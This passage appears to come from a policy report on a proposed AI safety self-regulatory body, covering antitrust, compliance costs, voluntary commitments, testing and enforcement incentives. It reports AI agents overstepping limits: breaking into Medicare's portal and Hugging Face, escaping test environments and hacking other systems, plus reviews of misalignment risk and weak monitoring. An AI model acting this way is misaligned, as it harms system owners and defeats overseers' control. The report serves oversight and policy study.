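The Hydrolevel ruling made the standard setter liable, while the Allied ruling made a company that packed the vote liable. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States*, filed in a case about egg producers, still cites the 1988 Allied decision for the point that trade association members often have reasons to restrain competition.

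Two lawsuits cannot show how often this happens, especially since companies usually leave less evidence than these did and some victims go out of business before they can sue. The cases do show that a company can exclude a rival without controlling the whole body. M&M needed only one subcommittee chairman, and the steel companies won by four votes. Allied's case also shows that intent is a poor guide, because a company can sincerely fear a product that also threatens its sales.

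### When a rule costs a newcomer more

Even a fair rule, adopted without a biased vote, can drive out small companies if compliance costs roughly the same regardless of a company's sales. For example, if testing, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, and companies earn 15% of sales as profit before paying for them, a company needs about $133 million in annual sales to break even.

| | Established company | Newcomer |
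|---|---|---|
| Yearly sales | $10 billion | $100 million |
| Profit before the rule | $1.5 billion | $15 million |
| Cost of compliance | $20 million | $20 million |
| Cost as a share of sales | 0.2% | 20% |
| Profit after the rule | $1.48 billion | Loss of $5 million |

The rule costs the established company $20 million. But if two such newcomers close and their customers move to the established company, it gains $200 million in sales and $30 million in profit, which would leave it better off than without the rule.

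In AI, this effect depends on which developers the law covers. Anthropic's proposed thresholds would cover developers that earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research. A $20 million cost would be at most 4% of sales for the first group and at most 2% of the research budget for the second. These figures support Thomas's view that compliance costs little compared with building a frontier model. They would not hold for a university, or for a small company that only adapts someone else's model, if the rules covered them too.

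### When a common rule helps a newcomer

A shared standard can also help newcomers. A hospital choosing between a famous lab's model and an unknown company's may pick the famous one because it cannot test either. If both had passed the same independent test, the unknown company could compete on price and quality. The law firm Epstein Becker Green accepts in *Antitrust Concerns with Standard Setting Programs* that standards can give buyers information they would struggle to get otherwise. US courts have also recognised that some standards reduce the cost of searching for a product.

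Indian Head sought approval for its plastic conduit because a place in the code would have persuaded inspectors and insurers to accept it. The code had kept the product out for years. The association approved plastic conduit for buildings under three storeys in its 1984 code and for all buildings in 1987, and the code could then help to sell it.

The benefit depends on newcomers getting tested promptly and on the same terms as everyone else. A lab that has to wait six months for a test its rivals get in a week would be worse off than if customers did not know about the test.

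### Who decides which models count

Because SAFA's founders would write the benchmarks that decide which models it covers, they could favor themselves without writing an obviously unfair rule. They could set the threshold low enough to burden smaller rivals, or choose tests that their own models already pass. Being covered also has an advantage, because members vote. Thomas wants the definition to include start-ups that build new models, so that someone represents their interests.

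Thomas would first cover any developer that maintains a model trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations, ten times Anthropic's figure. Only a handful of models on the market exceed that threshold, and the supervisor would later replace it with a test of what models can do. Frazier would have CAISI set the thresholds, because he thinks one expert body should make the decisions that need to be uniform. His specialised bodies could also spare single-purpose models from irrelevant tests, which would help smaller developers.

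A neutral definition would not prevent another case like Hydrolevel. Thomas would let member companies lend staff to the committees that draft rules, much as ASME relied on volunteers from industry. The supervisor would have to approve each new rule, but the letter that hurt Hydrolevel was an informal interpretation of an existing one. If an engineer on loan from a lab told a bank that a rival's model probably did not meet the standard, the rival could lose the bank's contract before any supervisor heard of it. Publishing every interpretation, as ASME began to do, would be an easy safeguard.

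Thomas also expects competition to make enforcement stricter, because each rule burdens some labs more than others and members want their rivals scrutinised. But competition also gives members a motive to press for rules that mainly hurt someone else. Thomas's safeguards are the board's independent majority and the joint election of its industry members, which would make it harder for a single lab to push through a rule designed for itself. However, joint election would do little to protect an open-weight developer if most voting members sold access only through their own servers.

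Under Thomas's plan, the public would pay for an open-weight model's first test, and whoever submitted a model that failed would pay for a retest. Foreign developers that keep their weights private would need certification before US cloud companies could offer their models. Thomas defends denying them a vote by pointing out that foreign companies already list shares in the United States under rules they did not write. He also notes that foreign nationals could not get the security clearances needed for some tests. For the long run, he favours Google's idea that countries should recognise one another's approvals, which would give foreign labs a regulator in which they had a say.

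### What rivals may agree on

US courts usually judge agreements on product standards by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. Labs that agree on a test for biological risk can still compete on when to release their models and what to charge. An agreement to delay releases directly restricts competition, so it is much harder to defend. Courts also scrutinize joint enforcement of a standard more strictly than agreement on its content, as the Supreme Court noted in Allied's case. SAFA would therefore run less legal risk by publishing tests than by having its members hold back models that failed them.

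In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked antitrust experts how the law should treat competing labs that agree to slow or coordinate releases for safety. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the agencies, such as a Justice Department letter on whether it would challenge a specific plan. One doubted that courts could count safety as a benefit, citing a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court refused to let engineers ban competitive bidding on safety grounds. Another warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards.

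Amodei called in September for an antitrust exemption that would let labs coordinate a slower pace of development. Three days later Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US antitrust agencies, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies seek both new regulations and an exemption. He feared the regulations would create barriers to entry and protect established companies from competition. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

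According to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*, a senior US official said that enforcers needed to hear more about proposed safety collaborations before judging them, while the EU's antitrust chief saw competition itself as a way to reduce the risks of AI. The labs took their request for an exemption to both Congress and federal regulators, and by October the Trump administration was calling it "moat-digging", as Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported.

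Congress has considered narrower exemptions. *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic* (Mills, 2026) describes a July bill by Senators Banks and Schiff that would protect labs when they share information about threats. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reports an attempt to attach an exemption to defence legislation. Labs can warn each other about a cyberattack without agreeing on when to release models, so an exemption limited to such warnings would pose little danger to competition.

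Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI already face a lawsuit, filed in September, that accuses them of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). The plaintiffs would have to show that the companies made such an agreement, which public calls for a slowdown do not prove.

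Labs may not need an antitrust exemption for much of what they want to do. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law already offers several ways to work together on safety, with different degrees of protection and oversight. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, calling the request for an exemption a ruse. The labs can also campaign together for a law that delays releases, because the 1988 ruling protects joint lobbying of governments. If Congress passed the waiting period that Amodei proposed in November, labs could obey it without antitrust risk, whereas a private agreement to wait the same number of days might be illegal.

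Thomas wants Congress to include an antitrust exception for safety work in the law creating his SRO. Until then, he suggests that the president use the Defense Production Act, which allows government-sponsored agreements between competitors, to let labs form an early version of the body. CAISI would approve its tests, and the government could buy only from companies that met them. Thomas expects the labs that joined first to shape norms that would probably last. He offers this as a reason to join, but it would also give companies left out at the start a reason to object.

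## How far the record carries over to the release of AI models

The labs that Thomas expects to be the first to join an AI body already belong to one, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. The forum's record and the labs' record on their other voluntary promises are more direct evidence of how the labs would treat SAFA than anything from accounting or forestry. But most of those promises demanded much less of the labs than holding back a finished model while a rival launches.

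### What the labs have done together

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit whose board has one executive from each of its six members. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). If a good AI engineer costs about $1 million a year, as Thomas estimates, the 2025 revenue would have paid for three.

Most of the Forum's output is guidance. Its annual report lists nine short briefs and four technical reports, on subjects such as when a model's biological knowledge should trigger stronger safeguards. The Forum also manages the AI Safety Fund, which its founders and several philanthropists support. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in November 2025. One recipient, SecureBio, built a 322-question test of whether a model can help someone solve practical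 problems in virus research.

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to tell one another about attacks on their models, weaknesses in their safeguards and dangerous capabilities. The Forum has since published a method for rating jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The method scores each jailbreak on how much it helps an attacker and how easy it is to find and use. The public can comment until 21 December 2026, according to the Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*.

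Competitors can share all this work without losing sales. The annual report mentions no inspections of members or penalties. 李佳 reports that a person who had worked with the Forum doubted another such body would solve the problem, because companies and policymakers sometimes respond to worries about risk by setting up a new institution.

### Promises each lab made for itself

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, on subjects such as outside testing and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of 16 companies had done what it promised.

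The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A zero means Wang and colleagues found no public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to publish its security arrangements. The scores therefore measure disclosure as much as conduct. The White House had not set up any way to check what companies did.

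The six highest scorers were the Forum's six members, each with at least 60%. Given the overall average, the other ten companies cannot have averaged more than about 47%. Membership may have helped, but the Forum admits only companies that can show a record on safety, so its members may already have been more careful before they joined.

The major labs have also published safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and how they will respond, but a lab can rewrite its own framework. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to slow or stop on its own if it could not give enough assurance about the risks. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility and listed steps that had cost Anthropic money, including strict biological safeguards and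 a delay to its Mythos model. The delay is good evidence that a lab will sometimes hold a model back without a rule requiring it, but the rewritten policy is a reason not to count on that.

### What outsiders learned, and when

METR, which tests AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's own risk assessments several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research. METR then updated its review and expected Anthropic to revise the public report accordingly.

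The next review concerned misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

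Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this review and did neither, which counts in its favour. It was less open about METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a real commercial concern, and it would be stronger in a body whose other members are those developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk had been low in mid-July but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

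The terms of access have improved. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have nearly the same access to its internal systems as its own risk team. Anthropic has no veto over METR's published risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). This is more than the GNI's assessors get. However, Anthropic granted the access voluntarily, and no law would stop the company from withdrawing it.

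Voluntary reporting worked badly after an accident in Australia. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister described the direct effects as minor but the incident as "completely unacceptable". Some of the delay may have come before OpenAI noticed the breach. In May the Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI belongs, had published a brief on incident reporting (listed in its *FMF Information Sharing*), but the brief was only advice.

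### Few payers in a close race

FINRA has thousands of member firms, so it can survive the loss of any one of them. Khan counts roughly five frontier labs. If SAFA's three founders funded it equally, the departure of one would remove a third of its budget, and SAFA would no longer cover that founder's models. The GNI was in a similar position in 2008.

Having few members can help a standard setter, as it did when INPO confronted chief executives in front of their peers. But the nuclear operators had little reason to fear competition from one another.

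Having few members also makes it hard to publish anything anonymously. The GNI can combine cases from 11 companies so that readers can't tell which company is involved in which case. If SAFA reported that one of three members had failed a test for biological weapons, customers would suspect all three. The two that had passed would want to clear their names, and any of the three might prefer that SAFA publish nothing.

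Competition between labs is probably the biggest difference from the earlier cases. A new accounting rule applies to every listed company, so none loses customers by obeying it. But a lab that delays a release may lose customers to a rival that launches first, and if it also holds the model back from internal use, it cannot use that model to build the next one.

Amodei adds a motive unrelated to sales. He told Calvin that Anthropic can push the industry towards safer practices far more effectively if it is at the frontier. Calvin had also criticised an Anthropic comment that "you can't do safety from second place". A lab that believes this will expect a delay to harm safety as well as sales, so an appeal to its conscience may not persuade it to wait.

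### What a test can prove

The rechecks in Gujarat relied on repeatable measurements, and the IWF's analysts apply a legal definition. Testers of frontier models often have neither.

Before Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June, METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model tested by METR had solved. METR did not have enough hard tasks ready to set an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. METR based that judgement partly on the trend in earlier models and partly on information from Anthropic, the company under review.

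Khan points out that testers have no agreed way to measure whether a model might escape its developer's control or speed up its own improvement. The Council on Foreign Relations article adds that a certificate covers a system at one moment, but the system keeps changing.

*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, supports the case for a specialised body. It draws on interviews with 50 experts on AI standards and concludes that the traditional international standards organisations should handle well-established problems and leave the newest technical questions to younger, faster institutions. Its case study was bias in language models, but the speed of change that worried the interviewees is at least as great for dangerous capabilities.

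A failed safety test is much stronger evidence than a passed one. If testers get a model to help with a cyberattack, they have found a danger, but if they don't, a more skilful attacker still might. A body that certified models as safe would therefore promise more than its tests could support, while one that reported flaws and checked the repairs would not. The Forum plans to find out whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings. If the ratings agree, a second team could check the first team's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat.

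### Whether one lab's accident hurts the others

Nuclear operators made INPO work partly because one plant's accident had hurt them all. The evidence that AI labs share this risk is mixed. During a safety test, a group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share code and models, and 李佳 reports that the break-in made the plans for SAFA more urgent. If a government restricts AI after one company's accident, its rules will probably cover the others too.

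A business that loses confidence in one lab's model can buy another lab's, so rivals may gain customers after a modest accident. No American utility could gain customers this way by selling electricity in another's region. The labs also have nothing like NEIL, the nuclear operators' shared insurer. They would all suffer from a disaster large enough to make lawmakers restrict the whole industry. That shared risk gives them a reason to prevent such a disaster, but much less reason to report smaller failures, whether a rival's or their own.

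### Models and labs that a release review would miss

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers an internal system called Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Mythos 5. A review that starts when a lab prepares to release a model would miss any model the lab uses only internally. FINRA's authority had a similar gap in the Madoff case.

Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a trial assessment of the risks from AI agents inside their companies for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Thomas would go further and require models to pass safety tests before developers could use them internally. Each lab would also appoint safety officers, perhaps licensed by the SRO, who could take concerns directly to its board. An officer who could lose that licence for staying silent, and who could find a job elsewhere, might report problems that an inspector would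 not find.

SAFA would also not cover developers outside it. The IWF can get non-members to act because the criminal law applies to them too, but a lab outside SAFA would face no such pressure to wait 30 days. If members waited and others did not, customers would move to the labs that had made the fewest commitments.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The earlier bodies could often repair some of the damage when they failed. FINRA orders brokers to repay customers, and the FASB eventually issued the rule it had abandoned ten years earlier. But a lab cannot recall model weights that others have downloaded or stolen. A reviewer with early access to every lab's models would also become a leading target for spies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article.

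Punishment after the event also deters less when the harm could exceed what a lab is worth. Suppose, for illustration, that a flaw has one chance in 10,000 of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion. A lab worth $500 billion could lose at most $500 billion, so its expected loss is at most $50 million, a twentieth of the public's. No fine or lawsuit after a disaster could close that gap, so the body would have to act before the release. It would sometimes delay a harmless model by mistake, but that loss would end when the model came out.

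### A decision on day 25

Suppose a body asks its members for 30 days to test each new model before release. One lab submits a model and plans to launch it on day 30. On day 20 the lab learns that a rival will launch a similar model on day 30 too. On day 25 the testers report that a simple trick gets the lab's model to help attack power grids.

A proper repair would take six weeks. The lab could instead spend two days on a filter that blocks the testers' own examples, launch on time and announce that it had fixed the problem. With a rival on the market, each week of delay would cost the lab $50 million in profit, so launching on time is worth $300 million. The lab can weigh this against the expected penalty, which is the chance that someone detects the remaining flaw multiplied by the size of the sanction. All the figures are illustrative.

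| | Voluntary body | Body with a compulsory levy | Supervised SRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of detection | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Sanction | $200 million | $200 million | $800 million |
| Expected penalty | $60 million | $120 million | $480 million |
| Gain from launching on time | $300 million | $300 million | $300 million |
| More profitable choice | Launch | Launch | Wait |

The voluntary body can expel the lab or criticise it in public, which might cost the lab $200 million in business. The body's testers may lose access once the review ends, so they have only a modest chance of finding that the filter is inadequate. Expelling the lab would also cost the body a large part of its income.

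A levy removes that worry and pays for testing after release, so the chance of detection doubles. But, as with the FASB, it does not give the body power to punish.

The SRO can add $600 million in fines and lost sales during a suspension, which makes waiting the better choice by $180 million. If the lab must pass the tests before release, it cannot lawfully launch on day 30. It would probably appeal to the supervisor, which would have five days to judge the flaw before the planned launch.

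The calculation assumes that the SRO punishes every violation it detects, but the NASD knew for years what its market makers were doing and left them alone. If an AI SRO punished only half of the violations it found, the expected penalty would fall to $240 million and launching would be profitable again. The supervisor's willingness to make the SRO act therefore matters as much as the size of the fine.

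The outcome also depends on whether the developer has a close rival. Without one, a delay might cost only $8 million a week, or $48 million over six weeks, which is less than even the voluntary body's penalty, worth $60 million. Such a body could have a perfect record while no rival was close and fail in its first close race. Early compliance would therefore be weak evidence that SAFA worked.

Labs don't base release decisions on calculations alone. Anthropic delayed Mythos, and some executives would refuse to launch a model with a known flaw regardless of the figures. Adding the lab's own $50 million risk from a disaster does not change any of the choices in the table.

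### Powers that governments already have

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their access to the EU market. It can fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). For a lab with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

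If detection of the flaw were certain to bring that fine, the sanction for the lab in the example would rise from $200 million to $800 million. The expected penalty would be $240 million under the voluntary body, which has a 30% chance of detecting the flaw, and the lab would still launch. It would be $480 million under the body with a levy, the same as under the SRO. The fine can deter a launch only if someone has the money and access to find the flaw.

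The Commission may soon test these powers. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that their agents escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that an exemption for research puts such testing outside the law, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If the lawyers are right, the EU's powers may also be weak over models that labs use only for their own research.

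California's SB 53 is in force. As signed in 2025, it requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The lab's announcement that it had dealt with the flaw might break that last rule. But the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the lab would gain $300 million by launching. The law is more useful for the records it creates, which a regulator or a court could use later.

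In its June plan, OpenAI treats New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as having the same core requirements, and asks Congress to adopt these nationally and override the state laws. Khan warns that Congress could remove the state rules years before the federal tests exist. Anthropic circulated a draft bill that, according to Calvin, would also have overridden much state law and made it very hard for the executive branch to block a model. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled this better.

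The federal government can also take a model off the market, as the June export controls on Fable 5 showed.

A private body could make these powers more useful by telling regulators what its testers find. The IWF already has such an arrangement with Ofcom. A similar agreement would have to override the confidentiality that labs now demand from their testers. It would also need a reporting deadline measured in hours, because a regulator that heard about the flaw on day 31 could no longer prevent the launch.
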